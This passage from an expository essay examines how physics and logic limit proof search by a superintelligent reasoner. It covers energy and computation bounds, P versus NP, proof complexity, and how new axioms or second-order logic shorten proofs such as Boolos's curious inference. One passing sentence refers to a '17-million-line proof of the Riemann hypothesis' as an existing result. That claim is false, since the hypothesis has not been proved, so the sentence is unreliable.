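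A reasoner could save energy by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, falls with the temperature. Empty space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will cool to about 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilisation could perform about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures by waiting until then. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing, because a computer can already transfer its disorder to other physical systems that are not fully disordered. Even at the final temperature, the total number of erasures would be finite. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated in 2004 that an observer in an accelerating universe could gather enough energy to process about 10<sup>120</sup> bits at that temperature, if each bit used only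 the minimum energy.

Reversible computing could allow more operations. By the formulas that Reilly and Lloyd give, a black hole with the mass of the Sun would have time for about 10<sup>156</sup> operations in the 2 × 10<sup>67</sup> years before it evaporated. They doubt that anyone could use it as a computer. It could store far fewer bits than it performed operations, so the waste bits from error correction would fill it up unless it made fewer than about one error in 10<sup>76</sup> operations. Reading the answer out of its radiation might also be hopelessly difficult.

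If the budget grew to 10<sup>156</sup> operations, a proof of 10<sup>130</sup> symbols might become feasible. But raising the number in Gödel's length sentence from 10<sup>130</sup> to 10<sup>1000</sup> would make the proof infeasible again, and the sentence would be only a little longer. Any finite budget leaves some short sentences with infeasible proofs.

A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking every even number. Physicists and logicians have imagined such machines, which would be more powerful than Turing's, but nobody has found a way to build one. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* states the usual view that no physical hardware can compute what a Turing machine cannot. This is a belief about physics, not a theorem. In Lloyd's model, even a universe that collapsed to a point would allow only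 finitely many operations. Its radiation would gain energy without limit, and the permitted speed of computation would go to infinity, but the time left would shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

### Trying every text of fifty characters

Suppose a machine looks for a proof by trying every possible text and, generously, that it needs only one operation to write and check each one. There are 2<sup>400</sup> texts of 400 bits, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>, which is more than Lloyd's limit on operations for the universe. At the usual 8 bits per character, 400 bits is 50 characters, the length of "There are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved".

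The table shows that the result depends little on the machine. For an Earth-sized computer, the table uses Bremermann's figure of 10<sup>93</sup>.

| Machine | Texts it can try | Longest length it can cover completely |
|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature computer that uses all the Sun's output for ten billion years and erases one bit per text | 4 × 10<sup>64</sup> | 214 bits (26 characters) |
| Computer with the Earth's mass, running for the age of the Earth | 10<sup>93</sup> | 308 bits (38 characters) |
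| Observable universe since the Big Bang | 10<sup>120</sup> | 398 bits (49 characters) |
| The same, a thousand times faster | 10<sup>123</sup> | 408 bits (51 characters) |
| Black hole of the Sun's mass, until it evaporates | 10<sup>156</sup> | about 517 bits (64 characters) |

Each extra bit doubles the number of texts to try, so a machine that runs a thousand times faster can search texts only about 10 bits longer in the same time (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). Going from a computer the size of the Earth to one the size of the universe adds only 11 characters. No improvement in hardware will let a machine find a one-page proof by trying all texts of that length. Thinking a million times faster than we do would therefore help a superintelligence little if it used the speed for blind search.

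Mathematicians regularly find proofs that are many pages long, so they must be doing something other than blind search. One method is to break a proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results that can be proved separately. Suppose a 400-bit proof consists of ten lemmas with 40-bit proofs, and the searcher knows which ten lemmas to aim for. Each lemma then takes at most 2<sup>40</sup> attempts, and all ten take about 10<sup>13</sup>. An ordinary computer making a billion attempts per second would finish in about three hours. Without the lemmas, even a computer made from the whole universe would be too small to find the same proof.

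Knowing where to look therefore helps far more than speed. Jutla and Sharma (2026), in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, argue that mathematicians get much of this knowledge by borrowing patterns from nature. In 1807, for example, Joseph Fourier wrote distributions of heat as sums of waves, long before anyone could justify the method rigorously. Such cases illustrate how a good idea can replace an impossible search, though they don't show that nature is the only source of useful patterns.

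The physical budget thus sets very different limits on writing a proof and on finding one. Given guidance on what to write, a machine can write or check an enormous proof, and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far below the limit. Without guidance, it may be unable to find even a one-line proof.

### A theory that needs a computer larger than the universe

The Fischer–Rabin theorem shows that some sentences of arithmetic with addition need enormous proofs, but it doesn't give a specific size at which this starts. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a result with specific sizes in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, published in a journal in 2002. The result comes from Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis.

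Their theory covers only whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. In it, one can compare numbers, add constants to them and state whether a number belongs to a set. For example, one can state that every non-empty finite set has a smallest member. An algorithm can determine whether each sentence in the theory is true.

Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that an electronic circuit that can tell whether any sentence of up to 610 symbols is true must have more than 10<sup>125</sup> gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The alphabet has 63 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits and the circuit needs 3,660 input bits. Even if its gates were no bigger than protons, the circuit would be too large for the known universe. They measured the circuit's size rather than its running time because a machine with a big enough table of answers can look up any of them quickly, and the gate count includes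 the table.

The proof counts the functions that a circuit with 430 input bits could compute. There are 2<sup>2<sup>430</sup></sup> of them and far fewer small circuits, so some of the functions need huge circuits. The proof then lists all the functions in a fixed order and takes the first one that needs a huge circuit. A sentence of 610 symbols can describe this function and state that its value for a given input is 1. With only a little extra wiring, a circuit that decided all such sentences would compute the function, so it must be huge too. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the trick to the Berry paradox about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase that itself names the number in eighteen.

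They extended the theorem to circuits that may use random bits and give a wrong answer up to a third of the time. Sentences of 614 symbols are enough for these circuits. They had no figure for quantum circuits, but guessed that sentences of a few thousand symbols would be enough.

This result shows that every circuit of up to 10<sup>125</sup> gates gets at least one sentence of 610 symbols wrong, but different circuits may fail on different sentences. It therefore doesn't show that any particular sentence is too hard for every computer. For any single sentence, either a circuit that always answers "true" or one that always answers "false" is correct, and the sentence may also have a short proof.

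The hard sentences could also be relatively few. If a circuit is wrong about only a few sentences, an engineer can add a table that corrects them. Stockmeyer and Meyer deduce from this that a circuit with fewer than 10<sup>124</sup> gates must be wrong about more than 10<sup>121</sup> sentences. This is still a negligible fraction of all 610-symbol sentences, and they could not prove that the true fraction is larger. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* adds that the theorem does not rule out a small algorithm that solves every sentence we could ever generate. Nobody could write out 10<sup>121</sup> sentences with 10<sup>120</sup> operations, so the sentences that such an algorithm gets wrong might never come up.

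### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

A proof can be short enough to write down and still be very hard to find. Dean and Naibo use the philosopher Michael Detlefsen's term "discovermental complexity" for the difficulty of finding a proof.

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast this difficulty has to grow. Suppose a machine is given a formula and a number n and must determine whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs in the worst case. Trying every text of n symbols takes a number of steps exponential in n. Gödel remarked that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n, and asked whether it might grow only as fast as n or n<sup>2</sup>.

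Gödel saw that a positive answer would have enormous consequences. One could choose n so large that a longer proof would be of no interest, and let the machine search. Apart from choosing axioms, a machine could then replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. If the search took n<sup>2</sup> steps, a modern computer could cover proofs of up to a million symbols in 10<sup>12</sup> steps, or a few minutes. Gödel thought it quite possible that φ grows this slowly. He knew of other problems where a good method is much faster than trial and error, and he asked whether this was true of testing whether a number is prime. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena gave a fast test for primes and proved that it always works.

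The question in the letter is essentially what computer scientists now call P versus NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which every correct "yes" answer has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Gödel's problem is in NP, provided that n counts as part of the input's length, because a machine can quickly check a proof of n symbols. It has also been proved NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

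The claim that P differs from NP is a conjecture, though 88% of those who replied to a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch believed it. Jutla and Sharma still treated the question as open in July 2026. One way to prove the conjecture would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than any fixed power of the input length n. Stockmeyer and Meyer's article reports that, as of 2002, the best lower bound anyone had proved for a problem in NP was about 3n gates. Later work has raised this only slightly.

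Knowing whether P equals NP would not settle what a superintelligence can do. If P equals NP, the best algorithm might still take n<sup>100</sup> steps to find a proof of n symbols, which is 10<sup>300</sup> steps for a proof of 1,000 symbols. If P differs from NP, every algorithm for proof search is slow on some statements, but those may not be statements anyone wants to prove. Dean and Naibo argue that mathematics will remain difficult, but they assume that the difficulty of the whole family of provability questions is a good measure of what mathematicians face. This is open to doubt, since a mathematician works on particular members of the family.

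### A number with two secret prime factors

A proof can be short but hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two randomly chosen 309-digit primes and publishes only the product, which has about 617 digits. Anyone who knows the two factors can prove in a few lines whether the smaller one ends in a 7, and a computer can check the proof almost at once. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of finding such factors from the product alone.

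Trying every possible factor would take up to about 10<sup>308</sup> divisions, far beyond Lloyd's limit. The number field sieve uses deeper facts about numbers and would need only about 10<sup>35</sup> operations. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, so even this method would take them about three million years.

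Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A superintelligence might find a much faster method for ordinary computers, and the belief that it couldn't is a conjecture based mainly on decades of failed attempts. In 1994, Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers, in which the number of steps grows only as a small power of the number of digits. Factoring this number is therefore infeasible today, but not because of a limit set by physics.

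### Long and hidden proofs in propositional logic

Propositional logic deals with statements built from true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. Checking every combination of values always proves a tautology, but 400 variables have 2<sup>400</sup> combinations.

A better proof system might give every tautology a short proof. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in the 1970s that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP equals coNP. The class coNP contains the problems for which a correct "no" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Recognising tautologies is one of them, because a single combination of values that makes a formula false proves that it is not a tautology. Jutla and Sharma note that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it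 is as hard as any in the class.

Most researchers conjecture that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, then in every proof system the shortest proofs of some tautologies grow faster than any fixed power of the tautologies' length. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP but may not follow from it. It concerns the length of proofs, whereas P versus NP concerns the effort of finding them.

For weak proof systems, logicians have proved lower bounds on proof length that don't rely on unproved conjectures. The best known of these systems is resolution, which many programs for solving logical puzzles are based on. It refutes a list of conditions, such as "x or y or not z", by showing that they can't all be true. Its only rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B", and a refutation ends when it reaches a condition that nothing can satisfy. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs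 exponentially long refutations to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. This fact is obvious even to a child, so the proofs are long because resolution is weak.

Even when a short resolution refutation exists, it may be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell formulas with short refutations from formulas whose refutations are all nearly exponentially long. It follows, under the same condition, that no algorithm can always find a refutation in time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the shortest one.

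For any formula F, Atserias and Müller construct a second formula stating that F has a short refutation. If some combination of values satisfies F, the second formula is false and has a short refutation itself. This refutation traces the supposed refutation of F back from its last line, at each step choosing a condition that those values violate, until it reaches a condition in F. That is a contradiction, because the values satisfy every condition in F. If nothing satisfies F, they show that every refutation of a suitable version of the second formula is extremely long. A program that was good at finding refutations could therefore tell whether F can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

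Stronger proof systems can have shorter proofs, but these do not seem easier to find. In the 1990s Krajíček and Pudlák showed that an efficient method of finding proofs in one such system would break RSA, the encryption scheme that relies on secret prime factors. The conclusion that proof search is hard in that system is again conditional, because it assumes that RSA is secure.

### Universal search and quantum search

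In 1973, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that is, in a sense, the best possible way to search for proofs. It runs all programs at once, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length. Whenever a program prints something, the algorithm checks whether the output proves the desired statement. If some program of L bits finds a proof in t steps, Levin's search finds one in about 2<sup>L</sup> × t steps, plus the time for checking.

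The factor 2<sup>L</sup> is the same for every statement, so Levin's search is provably as fast as any other method up to a constant factor. If P equals NP, then we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding short proofs. But for a program of only 400 bits, or 50 characters of code, the constant is 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>, which uses up Lloyd's whole budget. Marcus Hutter later reduced the factor to 5, but his method starts with a fixed delay that is also far too long for any physical machine. Knowing that a good method is somewhere on the list of all programs doesn't help much, because finding it requires another blind search.

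A quantum computer does better at blind search. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that it can find one item among N with about √N checks, so with 10<sup>120</sup> operations it could search about 10<sup>240</sup> texts. That covers all texts of 797 bits, or 99 characters. The longest proof blind search could find would be twice as long as before, but still only a line or two. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test candidates.

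Their theorem applies only to blind search. A quantum computer can gain much more when a problem has the right kind of structure, as Shor's method for factoring shows. Most researchers conjecture that NP-complete problems, including the search for short proofs, lack such structure. A proof of that conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP.

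## Shortening a proof with new axioms, stronger logic or better definitions

No machine could write out a PA proof of Gödel's length sentence G, but a reasoner need not stay within PA. Proof length depends on the formal system, and mathematicians adopt new axioms or a stronger logic when they have reason to. After such a change, a theorem whose proofs were all too long to write out can have a one-page proof. This is the strongest technical objection to the idea that proof length limits every reasoner.

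### Adding one axiom

Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" gives G a short proof. The earlier argument that G is true assumed only this axiom beyond PA, and one can formalise the rest of it in PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, G is true. With the new axiom, G follows in one more step. N affects the length of this proof only through the numeral used to write N. If N rises from 10<sup>130</sup> to 10<sup>1000</sup>, the numeral grows from 432 binary digits to 3,322, while the minimum length of a proof in PA alone grows by a factor of 10<sup>870</sup>.

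Other axioms have the same effect. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, considered a system T that contains basic arithmetic and a statement A that T cannot prove. Adding A as an axiom shortens the proofs of some of T's own theorems by more than any computable function. The reason is that a computable limit on the saving would let a machine decide what is provable:

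1. Take any statement S. In T with A added, "A or S" has a short proof, because A is an axiom.
2. T alone proves "A or S" exactly when T with the negation of A added proves S.
3. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of T with an l-symbol proof in the larger system had a proof of at most f(l) symbols in T. A machine could then check every T proof of "A or S" up to that length and find out whether T with the negation of A proves S.
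4. T with the negation of A is consistent, because T does not prove A, and it contains basic arithmetic. No machine can decide which statements it proves, so f cannot exist.

This argument never assumes that A is true. A false axiom that T cannot refute shortens proofs just as dramatically.

### Stronger systems of arithmetic

Gödel announced the first theorem of this kind in 1936. It compares proof lengths in arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic (PA) has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic also has variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. According to Ketland's restatement in *Some more curious inferences* (2005), for every computable function g, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof at one order is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the statement's shortest proof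 at the next order up.

Gödel counted the steps in a proof rather than the symbols, and he never supplied a proof of his theorem, according to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). Andrzej Mostowski in 1952 and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971 proved the version for symbols. Steps are harder to deal with because a single step can be a formula of any size. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version for steps. It gives an infinite family of universal statements that can each be proved in at most k steps at the higher order, for some fixed k, although no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them at the lower order. This could not happen with symbols, since only finitely many texts have k symbols or fewer.

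Some systems stronger than PA shorten proofs without proving anything new about numbers. One of Ketland's examples is ACA<sub>0</sub>, which extends PA with sets of numbers definable by formulas about numbers. Some of its proofs are vastly shorter than PA's. In this case the saving does have a computable limit. A machine can list all ACA<sub>0</sub> proofs of up to l symbols, search for a PA proof of each statement about numbers they prove, and report the length of the longest PA proof it finds. Each search ends because PA proves the statement too.

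The amount by which a new system shortens proofs can therefore exceed every computable bound only if the system also proves new statements about numbers, and a reasoner needs a reason to believe those statements.

### Lemmas and definitions

Mathematicians shorten most of their proofs without new axioms, by proving a lemma once and using it many times. In logic, the rule that permits this is called "cut". PA uses first-order logic, in which "for every" applies to individual objects but not to sets of them. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that one can remove every lemma from a proof in first-order logic, but the resulting proof may be enormous.

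The earlier example of "small" numbers shows why. With one lemma for each doubling, 432 lemmas are enough to prove that 2<sup>432</sup>, about 10<sup>130</sup>, is small. A proof without lemmas has to apply the axiom "if a number is small, so is the next one" separately to every number below 2<sup>432</sup>. If it left out some number k, we could read "small" as "no greater than k". Every axiom the proof used would then be true but the proof's conclusion would be false, which cannot happen in a valid proof.

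Lemmas about more complicated properties can shorten proofs even more. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed in 1979 that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials. In their sequences of theorems, the nth theorem has a fairly short proof with lemmas, but every proof without them has a length of at least about a tower of n twos. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) relates this growth to the shape of the proofs. For a short proof that a very large number is small, a diagram of how the formulas influence each other must contain cycles, and removing the cycles causes a similar explosion in the number of steps.

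Definitions can shorten a proof by letting one symbol stand for a long expression. If each of 40 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes about a trillion copies of the first. Adrian Mathias calculated in 2002 that the number 1, as defined in a treatise that a group of French mathematicians published under the name Nicolas Bourbaki, takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols to write out in full. A formal system can include rules for introducing definitions, so a claim about proof length has to specify whether the system has such rules.

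Lemmas and definitions cannot shorten every long proof. In first-order logic, the procedure for removing lemmas gives a computable limit on how much they can shorten a proof. Even in systems that allow lemmas, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos found an inference for which first-order lemmas are not enough, although a stronger logic makes it easy. Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, starts from five premises, in which s can be read as "the number after", f is a function of two numbers and D is an arbitrary property:

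1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. 1 has the property D.
5. For every x, if x has D, so does sx.

The conclusion is that f(ssss1, ssss1), which is f(5, 5), has the property D. This is plainly true if the argument is about whole numbers, because premises 4 and 5 imply that every whole number from 1 upwards has D, and f(5, 5) is one of them.

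However, f(5, 5) is immense. The first three premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2<sup>x</sup>, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, x) repeats the tower-building, which makes f(4, 4) a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, x) grows faster still.

A first-order proof without lemmas has to apply premise 5 to every number below f(5, 5), for the same reason as in the example of small numbers. First-order lemmas can shorten the proof by a tower of exponentials, but f(5, 5) is so large that the proof is still far too long. Boolos proved that any derivation of the conclusion in a standard textbook system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. A machine couldn't write that many even if its physical budget were 10<sup>1000</sup> times larger.

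Second-order logic allows "for every set" as well as "for every number", and it assumes that every condition one can express defines a set. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, gives a full version of the short proof. Its main steps are these:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains sx. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.
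2. By premises 4 and 5, the set of things with the property D is inductive, so everything in N has D.
3. If x is in N, so is f(1, x). This holds for x = 1 because f(1, 1) is s1, and it carries over from x to sx because f(1, sx) is only two steps after f(1, x).
4. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of f(sn, x). It holds for x = 1 by premise 1. If f(sn, x) is in N, then f(sn, sx) is too, because by premise 3 it equals f(n, f(sn, x)).
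5. So f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N. The number ssss1 is in N, which means that f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N and has D.

The proof shows that N is closed under f, so it never calculates f(5, 5), and the size of that number doesn't matter. In his 2005 article, Ketland says that the second-order proof fills less than a page even without abbreviations.

The premises and the conclusion don't mention sets, but the short proof depends on them. Boolos argued that first-order logic is a poor model of how people reason, because people easily recognise the inference as valid. His example certainly shows that a lower bound for a weak system can be irrelevant to anyone who knows some mathematics, since working mathematicians already use set theory.

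Ketland also gives more ordinary examples, such as the fact that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. This can be expressed in first-order logic without mentioning numbers, but he estimates that the shortest derivation would probably have more than 10<sup>8</sup> symbols. A computer could easily store that many, but no person would check them by hand. The same fact follows in a few lines from the general principle that if there are more people than houses, at least two people must share one.

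### What automated provers did with Boolos's problem

A machine that knows a short proof exists in a stronger logic may still not know how to find it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. The programs could not solve it without help.

The researchers then added two definitions, one for a set being inductive and one for f(x, y) belonging to every inductive set. Three programs now found proofs within the limit of 300 seconds of computing time: E in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When the researchers combined the definitions into one, E needed only 0.3 seconds. It also found the lemmas without being given them, including the crucial step from one row of f to the next, which surprised the researchers.

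In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), the same group repeated the experiment in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle's automatic search ran out of time on the original problem but succeeded once they supplied the definitions.

Benzmüller and colleagues attribute the failure to how such programs search. The cut rule allows any formula as a lemma, so a program that used it freely would have far too many possibilities to try. Designers therefore prefer methods that avoid cuts, but this also removes some short proofs from the search. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (October 2026), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto still judged the programs far too weak in general at introducing the necessary definitions.

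The missing idea was only two lines long and not especially obscure. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest a rule for finding such ideas. When a problem defines a function step by step, the rule is to introduce the smallest set that the steps generate and try to show that the function's values stay in it. A program with this rule might solve Boolos's problem without help, but other problems would need other ideas, and trying every possible definition would be another blind search.

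### Friedman's statements about trees

Harvey Friedman found statements that look more like ordinary mathematics and have long PA proofs. They come from a theorem about trees that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960. A tree here is a finite diagram that starts from a single point, the root, and branches without forming a loop. One tree fits inside another if its points can be matched to points of the other so that the branching pattern stays the same, although the larger tree may have extra points along the way. Kruskal's theorem is that in any infinite sequence of trees, some tree fits inside a later one.

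Friedman's finite version limits the size of the trees. For each number k, there is a number n such that in every sequence of n trees where the i-th tree has at most k + i points, some tree fits inside a later one. This follows from Kruskal's theorem. If no n worked for some k, there would be sequences of every finite length within these limits in which no tree fits inside a later one. Since there are only finitely many trees of each size, there would also be an infinite sequence of this kind, which Kruskal's theorem rules out.

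For a fixed k, Friedman's claim is that a suitable n exists, and a machine could check any proposed n by going through finitely many sequences of trees. PA can therefore prove the claim for each k separately, although it cannot prove it for all k at once. Friedman showed that for k = 10 the number of symbols in the shortest PA proof is at least the value of an exponential tower of 1,000 twos.

The proof is so long because n is so large. A PA proof that some number has a checkable property gives an upper limit on the smallest such number, and a short proof gives a comparatively low limit. For Friedman's statement, the smallest n is far above any limit that a proof of reasonable length could give.

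Yet the statement has a proof of a few pages in second-order arithmetic, using Kruskal's theorem. This proof needs a stronger assumption about sets. The usual proof of Kruskal's theorem defines a sequence of trees by referring to a collection of sequences that includes the one being defined. Such definitions are called impredicative, and some philosophers of mathematics have objected to them. Friedman showed that the systems usually taken to represent mathematics without impredicative definitions cannot prove the finite version for all k. Most mathematicians use these definitions without hesitation, so they can settle the case k = 10 even though the PA proof is too long to write down.

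### Long proofs in the stronger systems

In every example so far, a better system removed the need for a long proof, which supports the objection. But each better system has long proofs of its own. PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" is still a consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, so the no-bound theorem applies to it. It also has its own length sentence. Both remain true if we add the consistency of this larger system as a further axiom.

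Suppose that a reasoner keeps adding axioms instead of settling on one system, and that it is a computer program that takes no outside input. However subtle its procedure for choosing axioms, a machine could list every axiom that it would ever accept by running the program. All its systems together therefore form one formal system, in which a proof includes a record of the run that produced each axiom, so that a machine can check it. If this combined system is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof there.

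The combined system also has a length sentence, which states that the sentence itself has no proof of fewer than N symbols from any axioms the reasoner would ever accept. This sentence is true, but the reasoner's only proofs of it are infeasibly long. A second reasoner that believed the first one's axioms were consistent could prove it in a few pages. Changing systems therefore changes which statements have only long proofs, but doesn't eliminate such statements.

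### Reasons to believe a new axiom

A reasoner can always shorten a proof by assuming the conclusion. If it adopted "0 = 1" as an axiom, every statement would have a proof of a few lines. So a short proof in a new system settles a question only for someone who has reason to trust the system.

There is sometimes a very good reason to accept a new axiom. Anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers should also believe that PA is consistent, because true axioms don't lead to a contradiction. The assumption behind the short proof of G is therefore hardly more doubtful than PA itself.

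How much a reasoner has to believe about a new system also depends on the statement it wants to prove. If the statement says that every number has a property that can be checked by calculation, the reasoner only has to believe that the system is consistent and contains basic arithmetic. If such a system proved a false statement of this kind, it could also verify a counterexample by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. Consistency is not enough when the statement says that some number has such a property. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, but the new system proves that some number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction, and no such number exists.

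The evidence is less direct for axioms much stronger than ZFC, such as large cardinal axioms, which assert that extraordinarily large infinite sets exist. Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians might accept such an axiom, much as physicists accept a theory, if it gave short proofs of many results that one could also check by other means. On this view, an axiom's ability to shorten proofs is some evidence for it.

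This kind of evidence can mislead. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an especially strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC. A superintelligence might be much better than people at spotting such a contradiction, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem its accepted axioms, like ours, cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent and contain enough arithmetic.

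Ketland uses Boolos's inference to make a related point about nominalism, the view that numbers and sets do not exist. No nominalist could write out the first-order derivation, and the short proof assumes that sets exist. He concludes that nominalists cannot justify, by their own standards, the belief that the inference is valid.

### Turing's and Feferman's sequences of theories

Belief in a system supports belief in its consistency, so a reasoner could repeatedly add consistency axioms. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing studied how far a reasoner could get this way. The first system is PA, and each later one adds the axiom that the previous system is consistent. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the systems so far and continue from there.

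Turing proved that every true universal statement has a proof somewhere in such a sequence, one step after the first infinite stage. This isn't a real way round incompleteness, because it depends on a trick in how one describes the systems. In a simplified version of the trick, S is a universal statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and a program lists the axioms of PA while checking 0, 1, 2 and so on for a counterexample to S. If the program finds one, it adds "0 = 1" to the list.

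If S is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, so the axiom "the system that this program lists is consistent" is true. S also follows from this axiom in a few lines, because a counterexample to S would make the program list "0 = 1". But we can't know that the program lists only the axioms of PA unless we already know that S is true. All the useful content of the new axiom comes from S, even though the axiom looks like a harmless statement about PA.

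In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger principle than consistency: roughly, if a system proves each of the cases 0, 1, 2 and so on of a statement, then the statement holds for every number. He showed that suitable sequences of this kind reach every true statement of arithmetic, including those that are neither existential nor universal. But neither his theorem nor Turing's gives a reasoner a general way to recognise a suitable sequence. No program can list exactly the right choices, because it could then be used to list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

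### How much information axioms contain

Chaitin's best-known theorem comes from the same 1974 article as the function e(n). It concerns the shortest program that prints a given sequence of zeros and ones. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most sequences have no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

The theorem is that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular sequence requires a program longer than L bits. Suppose a 10,000-bit program can list a system's theorems, and another 1,000 bits make it search for a theorem of the form "no program of 11,000 bits or fewer prints x" and then print x. If the search succeeded, this 11,000-bit program would print x, contradicting the theorem it had found. A consistent system therefore has no such theorem.

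Statements of this form are still nearly always true of long sequences. If someone tosses a coin 20,000 times, the chance that a program of 11,000 bits or fewer prints the result is less than 1 in 2<sup>8,999</sup>. So a reasoner with a coin can get an axiom that is almost certainly true and that its own system could never prove. The tosses break the assumption that the reasoner takes no outside input, but axioms about them are unlikely to help with other questions.

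The unprovable statements in Chaitin's theorem are universal and independent of the system, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute them, so the theorem doesn't directly concern proofs that are too long. But it shows that a reasoner needs ever more information in its axioms to settle some families of questions. One such family concerns the values of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before stopping. ZFC cannot determine all of those values.

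Chaitin took his theorem to mean that a system cannot prove more than the information in its axioms allows. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected in 1998 that the limit L is a poor measure of a system's strength, and he seems to be right. Adding a million bits of coin-toss results to PA would let it prove almost nothing else, whereas adding the short axiom "PA is consistent" makes some proofs enormously shorter. So the theorem doesn't show that a superintelligence would need impractically long axioms for the questions people care about.

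### The order of "every" and "some"

The objection succeeds against the claim that some particular statement is too hard for every reasoner. The theorems show that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has theorems with no feasible proof in that system, but they do not show that a particular theorem has no feasible proof in any acceptable system. Every true statement has a one-line proof in a true system that includes it as an axiom. The theorems leave open whether anyone would have good reason to accept that system, or another in which the proof is short. "Acceptable" has no mathematical definition, so it is hard to see how a theorem of this kind could settle the question.

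The objection does not refute the weaker claim that no single method gives every provable statement a feasible proof. If a program can carry out a method for choosing axioms, and the method never leads to a contradiction, the no-bound theorem applies to everything the method yields. A superintelligence with better judgement about axioms than ours would have feasible proofs of many statements that are out of our reach, but it would still lack them for infinitely many provable statements.

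## Reaching an answer without a full proof

A reasoner with no feasible proof of a statement may still find out whether it is true. It can question someone who claims to know the answer or collect evidence that falls short of proof.

### Checking a claim with random questions

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study proofs conducted as a conversation. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker with very little that a claim is true. The checker asks questions that depend on random numbers. It must accept a true claim from an honest prover and be very likely to reject a false one, however the prover cheats.

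Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an example in 1989. In their protocol, the prover claims that a certain number of combinations of values make a formula of propositional logic true. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" has eight possible combinations, and the prover claims that four of them make it true.

Both sides first turn the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not y or z" becomes 1 − y + yz. The product of the two,

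g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz),

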